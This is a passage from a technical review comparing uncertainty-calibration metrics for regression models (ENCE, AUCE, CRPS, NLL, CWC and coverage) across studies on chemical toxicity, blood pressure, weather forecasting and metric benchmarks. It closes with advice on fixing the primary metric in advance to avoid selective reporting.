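The checks also agreed in a study of chemical safety, but the size of the difference depended on the measure. In *Uncertainty-aware machine learning to predict non-cancer human toxicity*, von Borries, Beckwith and colleagues (2026) predicted the lowest dose at which a chemical causes harm. They had data on 2,357 chemicals for reproductive and developmental effects and 1,845 for other non-cancer effects.

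The comparison covered random forests, with intervals set by conformal prediction, and Bayesian neural networks, which learn a distribution for each weight instead of a single value.

| | Average coverage gap | ENCE, reproductive effects | ENCE, other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal random forest | 1.2% | 16.6% | 13.4% |
| Bayesian neural network | 5.0–5.1% | 21% | 20% |

The neural network's coverage gap was about four times as large, but its ENCE was at most 1.5 times as large. Noise explains part of the difference between these ratios, because each bin held only 42 to 49 chemicals. With bins that small, even a perfectly calibrated model with Gaussian errors would have an ENCE of about 8%.

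The neural network's intervals were too wide. If its errors were Gaussian, a coverage gap of 5% would mean that σ was about 17% too large, which by itself would give an ENCE of about 15%. Noise could explain much of the rest. The random forest's coverage was almost perfect, but its ENCE was well above 8%, so its uncertainties were probably still wrong at some values of σ. Conformal prediction does not correct this. Heavy-tailed errors would also raise the random forest's ENCE.

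von Borries and colleagues then trained the random forest on a wider set that included metals and other inorganic compounds. For the non-reproductive effects, the typical σ for ordinary chemicals was 0.82 and the typical error 0.72, on a scale where 1 is a factor of ten in dose. For the added compounds these values were 1.00 and 1.04. The model was therefore underconfident about the familiar group and slightly overconfident about the other.

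### Blood pressure from pulse signals

Besides the heart-rhythm task discussed earlier, Bench and colleagues estimated blood pressure from ten-second pulse recordings taken with a light sensor during surgery. Seven of their eight techniques apply to regression, and they also tested several combinations.

The experiments used a smaller and a larger network. One test set contained 51,720 recordings from 1,293 patients who also appeared in the training data, and the other contained 57,600 recordings from 144 new patients. The table shows four techniques that used the larger network to predict systolic pressure, the higher of the two blood-pressure readings, for patients already in the training data. The coverage error is based on the gaps between coverage and confidence level over a range of levels. ENCE uses 15 bins.

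| Technique | CRPS (mmHg) | Coverage at ±1σ divided by its target | Coverage error | ENCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC-Dropout | 5.99 | 1.085 | 0.008 | 6.2% |
| Ensemble with isotonic regression | 6.16 | 1.047 | 0.002 | 8.4% |
| Quantile regression with σ scaling | 6.71 | 1.041 | 0.005 | 2.7% |
| Single network with conformal prediction | 6.62 | 1.001 | 0.014 | 7.3% |

Each technique was the best, or joint best, of all those tested on one of the four measures. Conformal prediction gave almost exactly the right coverage at ±1σ, the level the researchers had adjusted it for, but did poorly across the other levels. Quantile regression, in which a network predicts the ends of an interval directly, had the lowest ENCE after scaling but was less accurate than MC-Dropout, and so had a worse CRPS.

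On the smaller network, MC-Dropout had the lower coverage error (0.001, against 0.003 for the ensemble), but the ensemble had the lower ENCE (2.5%, against 8.5% for MC-Dropout). Both coverage errors are small, so the difference in ENCE matters more, and it favours the ensemble.

One scaled version of quantile regression had an ENCE of only 1.7% and coverage within 1% of the target at ±1σ and ±2σ, but scaling had barely reduced its coverage error, from 0.023 before recalibration to 0.020. Biased predictions could explain this, because ENCE and the coverage of symmetric intervals can both miss bias. Isotonic regression, which can correct some kinds of bias, reduced the coverage error to 0.001 and made the predictions slightly more accurate.

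### Recalibration and new patients

Recalibration helped with patients in the training data and often made matters worse for new ones. These are the results of σ scaling for the larger network's ensemble, again for systolic pressure:

| Test patients | Scaling | Coverage at ±1σ divided by its target | Coverage error | ENCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the training data | Before | 1.107 | 0.013 | 10.3% |
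| | After | 1.031 | 0.007 | 8.2% |
| New | Before | 1.000 | 0.006 | 4.1% |
| | After | 0.930 | 0.009 | 10.7% |

In both cases scaling reduced σ. This was appropriate for the familiar patients, whose intervals had been too wide. The new patients' intervals were already the right width, so scaling made them too narrow, and both checks detected this.

The recalibration set for new patients contained 16,200 recordings but only 45 people, so a few unusual patients could have changed the scaling factor considerably. Bench and colleagues suggest that the recalibration and test patients may have been too different, but they do not rule out a problem with their implementation of the methods. They draw no firm conclusions about which technique is best for new patients.

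The checks sometimes gave conflicting results about whether scaling made calibration worse. For diastolic blood pressure (the lower reading), scaling the smaller network's ensemble reduced the coverage error from 0.0004 to 0.0001 but raised ENCE from 4.8% to 6.9%. Coverage at ±1σ went from 1.2% above its target to 4.2% below.

### Weather ensembles

Weather forecasters often report the ratio of spread to error together with a rank histogram, the ensemble version of the histogram of u values. To make it, they sort the ensemble members for each case and record where the true value falls among them. If the ensemble is calibrated, every position is equally likely and the histogram is flat.

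The ratio and the histograms agree for the AI model in *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026). In nine-member forecasts for 2020, the ratio was within 4% of 1 for every variable from the third day onwards, and the histograms were nearly flat. But both checks pool all the cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence of calibration than a good AUCE together with a good ENCE.

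A rank histogram can also reveal a bias that the ratio doesn't show. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports ratios between 0.91 and 1.10 for its six main variables on the first day. The true height of the 500 hPa pressure level, one of these variables, was above every ensemble member in 3.6% of cases and below every member in 1.7%. Both figures would be 2% for a calibrated ensemble. The forecasts were slightly too low on average, and increasing the spread would not correct this.

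*Xaurora* adds a comparison grouped by spread. The raw ensemble had too little spread, so its developers multiplied each member's deviation from the ensemble mean by a factor that depended on lead time and the spatial scale of the weather pattern. They fitted the factors to 2021 forecasts and tested them on 2022. The overall ratio moved close to 1, the histograms became nearly flat, and CRPS improved by up to 15%.

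The error-based plot improved less. Its points moved closer to the diagonal, but the slope stayed the same, and the forecasts remained overconfident where the spread was small. The correction enlarges the differences between members, so it has the least effect where the members agree, even if they are all wrong.

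## Benchmarks of the metrics themselves

Studies of trained models can show that two measures disagree, but not which one is right, because nobody knows the true uncertainty of a real prediction. Some researchers have therefore tested the metrics themselves, but their recommendations differ.

### Thirteen metrics on 26 data sets

*Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (Wibbeke, Schönfisch et al.; journal version 2026) compares 13 metrics on 16 real and 10 synthetic data sets. The real ones have between 164 and 34,941 samples and cover subjects such as wine quality, concrete strength and power plant output. The synthetic ones have 1,000 samples each and follow known formulas without noise, so a model's errors come only from its imperfect fit. For each data set, the researchers trained an ensemble of five small networks on 70% of the samples and tested it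 on the rest.

They reasoned that a good model should look good by every metric. If so, two metrics that both measure calibration should put the data sets in a similar order, from the best-calibrated model to the worst. On the real data, they found two groups of metrics that agreed internally:

| Group | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Scoring rules and related measures | NLL, CRPS, interval score, pinball loss, RMSE, sharpness |
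| Coverage at many levels | Kuleshov's calibration error, ECPE, QCE |
| No consistent group | ENCE, UCE, coverage at the 95% level, CWC |

The interval score is an interval's width plus, when the outcome falls outside the interval, a penalty proportional to how far outside it falls. The pinball loss works similarly for a single predicted quantile.

The two groups of metrics often gave contradictory results. For one data set, the model was highly reliable according to the scoring rules but the worst of all according to the coverage metrics. The metrics fell into the same groups on the synthetic data. Wibbeke and colleagues conclude that the disagreement comes from the metrics and not from noise in the data.

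### Is ranking data sets a fair test?

This conclusion depends on comparing models of different quantities, and many of the metrics aren't suited to that. CRPS, RMSE, sharpness and the interval score all have the units of the outcome. The researchers divided each metric by its average over the data sets before plotting, but this doesn't change the order or remove the units.

Suppose one model's errors have a standard deviation of 10, and it correctly predicts σ = 10. Another model, on a different data set, has errors with a standard deviation of 1 but predicts σ = 0.5. If the errors are Gaussian, the first model has a CRPS of 5.6 and an ENCE of 0, while the second has a CRPS of 0.61 and an ENCE of 1. The two metrics rank the models in opposite orders, and both rankings are correct, because the second model's forecasts are closer to the outcomes but its uncertainties are less well calibrated.

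Scaling every outcome to the same range would remove the units but wouldn't solve this problem, because some quantities are easier to predict than others. The first group probably reflects this difference in difficulty. It includes sharpness, which doesn't use the outcomes, and RMSE, which doesn't use σ.

ENCE and AUCE also depend on the size of the data set, so a ranking by either metric partly reflects sample size. The smallest data set has about 49 test cases, or about five in each of the ten equal bins assumed here, and the largest has about 10,500. A perfectly calibrated model with Gaussian errors would have an expected ENCE of about 25% on the smallest and 1.7% on the largest. Its expected AUCE would be 0.044 and 0.003, respectively.

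Comparing several models on one data set avoids these difficulties. Scalia and colleagues compared three methods this way, and AUCE, MCE and ENCE all gave the same ranking.

### The coverage width-based criterion

One of the metrics outside both groups, the coverage width-based criterion (CWC), did particularly well in the later tests. It combines the coverage of the intervals at one confidence level with their width. If W is the average width divided by the range of the outcomes, C is the coverage and p is the confidence level, then

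CWC = W if C ≥ p

CWC = W × (1 + exp[η(p − C)]) if C < p

A lower score is better. The constant η sets the penalty for low coverage and is usually 50. In the ten-prediction data set, the 95% intervals contain eight outcomes, so coverage is 0.15 too low and the penalty multiplies the width by about 1,800.

The score also jumps when coverage falls below the target. With 1,000 predictions, a model whose 95% intervals contain 950 outcomes gets a score of W. If they contain 949, the score is 2.05W. A perfectly calibrated model's intervals contain fewer than 950 outcomes about half the time.

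More fundamentally, CWC isn't a proper scoring rule. Intervals of zero width get the best possible score, 0, although they contain almost no outcomes. *Discussion of “Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm generation forecasts”* (Pinson and Tastu, 2014) gives an example in which the coverage is also correct. The outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and are most common near the two ends. The ideal central 90% interval runs from 0.017 to 0.983, so its CWC is 0.966.

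A forecaster who knows nothing about the distribution can get a better CWC than the ideal intervals do. This forecaster states the interval from 0 to 1 in a randomly chosen 90% of cases and the single point 0.5 in the rest. Coverage is exactly 90% and the average width is 0.9, so CWC is 0.9. The interval score correctly ranks the ideal intervals ahead, at 0.98 against 1.65 for the random ones. Pinson and Tastu recommend a score of this kind instead of CWC.

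*Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining* (2025) still uses CWC as its primary metric, again with η = 50.

### Before and after recalibration

The benchmark's recalibration test is more convincing because it compares each model before and after recalibration. Wibbeke and colleagues recalibrated the models for the 16 real data sets with isotonic regression, variance scaling and two methods that fit a flexible correction with a Gaussian process. They recorded the relative change in every metric and ignored changes of 3% or less.

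For nearly every combination of data set and method, at least one metric improved while another got worse. The scoring rules often changed very little, while the coverage metrics changed more, in both directions.

Some of this conflict was unavoidable because the 13 metrics include sharpness. Correcting an overconfident model means increasing σ, which improves coverage but by definition worsens sharpness. Other changes may have been noise. Wibbeke and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't establish whether the models were miscalibrated to begin with. If a model has an ENCE of 5.6%, even a rise of 0.2 percentage points counts as a deterioration.

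Even so, the test shows that a researcher could present the same recalibration as a success or a failure, depending on which metrics they reported.

### Four introduced faults

To find out which metrics were right, Wibbeke and colleagues needed forecasts with a known uncertainty. They kept the true values y from the real data sets but replaced the models' predictions with simulated ones:

1. They calculated a σ for each case from a formula that combined a wave-shaped function of y with random noise.
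2. They drew the prediction from a Gaussian with mean y and standard deviation σ.
3. They computed all the metrics on these predictions.
4. They introduced a fault, computed the metrics again and checked whether each had become at least 3% worse.

The faults and the main results were as follows.

| Fault | Result |
|---|---|
| Every σ multiplied by 0.9 | Coverage metrics almost always detected it; scoring rules generally did not |
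| σ multiplied by factors from 0.9 to 1.1 | Mixed results; some coverage metrics improved, while ENCE usually detected it |
| Every prediction multiplied by 0.9 | Most coverage metrics and most of the ungrouped metrics detected it; among scoring rules, NLL did, but others improved |
| Predictions multiplied by 0.9 to 1.1, σ by 1.1 to 0.9 | ENCE, CWC, UCE and NLL usually detected it; coverage metrics improved on about half the data sets |

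The researchers considered the last fault the most realistic and repeated the experiment 100 times to count how often each metric detected it. CWC was the most stable, and ENCE was slightly more reliable than UCE. The metrics detected the fault least often on the two smallest data sets, which had 164 and 206 samples.

They recommend ENCE over CWC for practical use because CWC covers only one confidence level and requires a choice of η. They describe ENCE as free of such parameters, although it does require choosing the number of bins. They used ten and report that using seven or fifteen made no substantial difference.

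### What the 3% threshold measures

An exact calculation for the first fault shows why the scoring rules seemed insensitive. The table assumes Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1.

| Metric | σ correct | σ 10% too small | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 0.564 | 0.566 | +0.3% |
| NLL | 1.419 | 1.431 | +0.8% |
| Interval score, 95% level | 4.68 | 4.78 | +2% |
| ENCE, 1,000 predictions in 10 bins | 5.6% | 11.4% | about +100% |
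| AUCE, 1,000 predictions | 0.010 | 0.034 | about +240% |
| CWC, as a multiple of the correct W | 1.0 | 4.5 | +350% |

All three scoring rules correctly get worse, but by less than 3%, so the fault would count as undetected in the benchmark. Most of each score comes from the unpredictability of the outcomes, which σ can't change. A calibration error starts near zero, so even a small fault increases it by a large percentage.

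The percentage rise in NLL isn't meaningful because it depends on the units. In units where the same errors had a standard deviation of 0.25, NLL would start at 0.033, and the same rise of 0.012 would be 37%.

The experiment also measured detections but not false alarms. Every change was a fault, so a metric that rose after any change would have detected every fault. This is a real concern because CWC jumps at the target coverage.

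The second fault puts the coverage metrics at a disadvantage for a different reason. Intervals up to 10% too narrow largely cancel those up to 10% too wide, so pooled coverage at the 95% level falls by only about 0.15 percentage points. This change is so small that whether the score rises or falls is a matter of chance. If the factors are unrelated to σ, they should also nearly cancel within each ENCE bin and raise RMV by only 0.2%, so it is unclear why ENCE did much better here.

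### Were the scoring rules wrong?

When Wibbeke and colleagues multiplied every prediction by 0.9, the scores improved under several scoring rules. The researchers treat this as a mistake, but the predictions may have become more accurate.

Each simulated prediction is y + σe, where e is a random number from a standard Gaussian. After multiplication by 0.9, the error is

0.9(y + σe) − y = −0.1y + 0.9σe

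and the mean squared error changes from E[σ²] to 0.01E[y²] + 0.81E[σ²]. The multiplication therefore lowers the squared error whenever

0.01E[y²] < 0.19E[σ²]

It adds a bias of a tenth of y but removes a tenth of the noise, which is worthwhile if the noise is large enough.

Whether it was large enough depends on how the researchers scaled their data. They scaled "all features" to between 0 and 1, which may or may not include the outcome y. This matters because their formula for σ adds a term between 0 and 1, whatever the units, to a term equal to 5% of the outcome's range R. It then adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05R. For outcomes spread evenly from 0 to R, the two possibilities give very different results:

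| | R = 1 | R very large |
|---|---|---|
| E[σ²] | 0.43 | 0.0048R² |
| E[y²] | 0.33 | 0.33R² |
| RMSE after multiplying by 0.9 | 10% lower | 23% higher |

With R = 1, CRPS would also fall, by slightly less than RMSE. The benchmark improvements are what one would expect if the outcome was scaled too, in which case the scoring rules were correct. With a large R, the squared error would fall only if most outcomes were close to zero compared with the range.

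If the outcome were scaled to run from 0 to 1, the simulated forecasts would also be very poor. Their typical σ would be about 0.66, whereas predicting 0.5 every time would give an RMSE of 0.29.

ENCE was also correct. With R = 1, most errors become about 10% smaller while σ stays the same, so the model becomes underconfident. Its calibration therefore got worse even though its forecasts improved. NLL's different result probably comes from the roughly 1.5% of cases in which the formula sets σ to a tiny minimum value. In those cases, a shift of a tenth of y can be very many standard deviations, and NLL grows with the square of that number.

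The underlying problem is that the simulated predictions were not auto-calibrated. Auto-calibration is the strongest form of calibration and requires the outcomes to follow the stated distribution among cases with the same forecast. The researchers drew each prediction around the outcome, so the squared error averages σ² at every σ, which is the property ENCE tests. Coverage is also correct because the errors are Gaussian. But if the outcome never exceeds 1 and the model predicts 1.5, the true values in such cases can't be centred on 1.5. Moving the prediction towards the possible values improves the forecast, and a proper scoring rule should give it a better score.

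Wibbeke and colleagues concede in their conclusion that ENCE "benefits from structural advantages", and the abstract of the journal version recommends ENCE and CWC only within their "Gaussian uncertainty-based test framework". The experiment shows that ENCE responds well to errors in the size of σ and to some errors in the mean when the noise is Gaussian, but not that it is the best metric for real errors, whose shape is unknown.

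### How many samples are enough?

Wibbeke and colleagues recommend at least 500 to 1,000 samples for about ten bins. They found that 100 samples per bin were enough on average, though they call this an educated guess. Their figure is a reasonable minimum for finding large faults. With 1,000 predictions, the expected ENCE roughly doubles if σ is 10% too small, but rises only from 5.6% to 6.8% if σ is 5% too large, a change within the normal variation between test sets.

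More test cases also can't remove the variation from training. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, trained six methods on random samples of 30 to 500 cases, using 50 samples of each size, and evaluated them on a fixed test set. They estimated the probability that one method was truly better than another on CRPS.

Zhan and colleagues found no sample size that was sufficient on every data set. For data on the energy efficiency of buildings, the probability that MC-Dropout was better than an ensemble was 1.000 with 50 training cases and 0.019 with 200. For concrete strength, it was 0.450 with 200 cases, and the comparison was still inconclusive with 500. CRPS varied much less than NLL between training samples. Coverage was unreliable with fewer than 100 training cases. With 50, the coverage of one method's 90% intervals had a standard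 deviation of 17 percentage points.

### A benchmark with a different winner

In a smaller comparison, Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues reached a different conclusion. They tested AUSE, NLL, the rank correlation between σ and error size, and Kuleshov's calibration error, which is based on one-sided coverage. They judged calibration error the most stable and interpretable of the four. They didn't test ENCE.

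Part of their case rests on how the metrics changed with the size of the test set. They computed each metric on 100 independent test sets of each size, from 8 to 65,536 simulated cases. Calibration error changed the least, followed by AUSE. All four metrics had settled by about 1,000 cases.

This result depends on measuring changes in absolute terms. If the squared gaps are averaged over the levels, a perfectly calibrated model with M test cases has an expected calibration error of 1/(6M). For 1,000 cases this is 0.00017, which fits the values of 0.0001 to 0.0003 that Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues report for the true distributions. For 64 cases it is 0.0026, which is about 16 times as high, but the difference would be invisible on a plot of NLL. The same metric would look very unstable if measured by relative changes, as Wibbeke and colleagues did.

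The two benchmarks also tested different faults. On the two-branch data of Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues, described earlier, the ensemble summarised by one Gaussian had a calibration error of 0.0229, against 0.0018 for the model that could represent both branches. ENCE would probably not have detected this failure, since the ensemble's σ matched the distance to the branches. Wibbeke and colleagues introduced no faults in the shape of the distribution, so their test did not measure the coverage metrics' ability to detect them.

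Calibration error doesn't show how wrong the predictions can be, as Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues acknowledge. They tested a network that estimates the shift between the left and right images of a stereo camera, and added increasing amounts of noise to the images. The average error rose from 1.0 to 5.5 pixels and NLL more than doubled, but calibration error fell from 0.27 to 0.17 and AUSE from 0.16 to 0.10. They take these lower scores as a sign that the uncertainty estimates handled the noise well, even though the predictions were much less accurate.

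For heavy-tailed errors, Pernot (2024) recommends yet another metric, coverage at the 95% level. Neither of the two benchmarks tested such errors systematically.

### Judging metrics by decisions

Another way to compare metrics is to ask whether a better score leads to better decisions. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen et al., 2026) calls a metric decision-aligned if it ranks forecasts in the same order as their average usefulness over some range of decisions.

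One of their examples is selective prediction, in which a user either accepts a prediction or passes the case to an expert. The loss is the squared error if the user accepts the prediction and a fixed amount c if the user consults the expert. The best policy for someone who trusts the model is to accept the prediction when σ² is at most c.

The two weather models from earlier both have an ENCE of 0, so ENCE can't predict the difference in their users' average losses when c = 1. The informed model's σ is 0.5 on settled days and 2 on changeable days. Its user accepts the predictions on settled days, with an average loss of 0.25, and consults the expert on changeable days, with a loss of 1, so the overall average is 0.625. The constant model's σ² is always 2.125, so its user consults the expert every day, with an average loss of 1.

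Schneider and colleagues prove that calibration errors are never decision-aligned for problems like this one. The loss from a decision depends only on the prediction and outcome for that case, but a prediction's effect on a calibration error depends on the other predictions in the calculation.

NLL is aligned, but only if the costs have an odd distribution. Suppose each cost c has a weight of 1/c², starting from a tiny minimum ε. The weighted cost of one prediction is then

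∫ from σ² to ∞ of (y − μ)²/c² dc + ∫ from ε to σ² of 1/c dc = z² + ln σ² − ln ε

The first integral covers the costs at which the user accepts the prediction, and the second covers those at which the user consults the expert. The result is twice the Gaussian NLL, apart from a constant. A cost of 0.1 gets a hundred times the weight of a cost of 1, so NLL mostly reflects cases where expert help is almost free. Schneider and colleagues call this weighting pathological because uncertainty estimates matter least in those cases.

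They propose averaging the results over a realistic range of costs. This is sensible for choosing between models when the decision is at least roughly known. It doesn't replace a calibration check, since a poor average doesn't show whether σ is too small, too large or uninformative.

### Choosing the metric in advance

Since no metric performs best on every benchmark, researchers can usually defend using any of several, which makes selective reporting easy. If a recalibration method has no real effect, and each of five independent metrics is equally likely to improve or worsen by chance, at least one will improve 97% of the time. Real metrics are correlated, so the chance is lower, but researchers can also choose the number of bins, the confidence levels, and whether to use one-sided or symmetric intervals.

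Developers can also select a favorable measure when the differences between methods are real. In the blood-pressure study, each of four techniques was best or tied for best on one of four measures. The developer of any of them could have reported accurate results on that measure alone.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, describes this as a way researchers cheat themselves. In its example, one method won on validation accuracy at a given step and another won on the highest reward. It recommends choosing the metric before the experiment, matching it to the claim, and reporting every metric for every method. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, recommends choosing one primary metric and a few secondary ones, and reporting them even when they are unfavourable.

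The intended use of a regression model can determine the primary metric. A team that publishes 95% intervals could choose coverage at that level, while a team that supplies variances to a Kalman filter could choose ENCE. The plan should also fix the details that can change the result, including the number and type of bins, the confidence levels and the smallest difference that will count as an improvement. For ENCE, that difference should be larger than the chance variation expected on a test set of the planned size.
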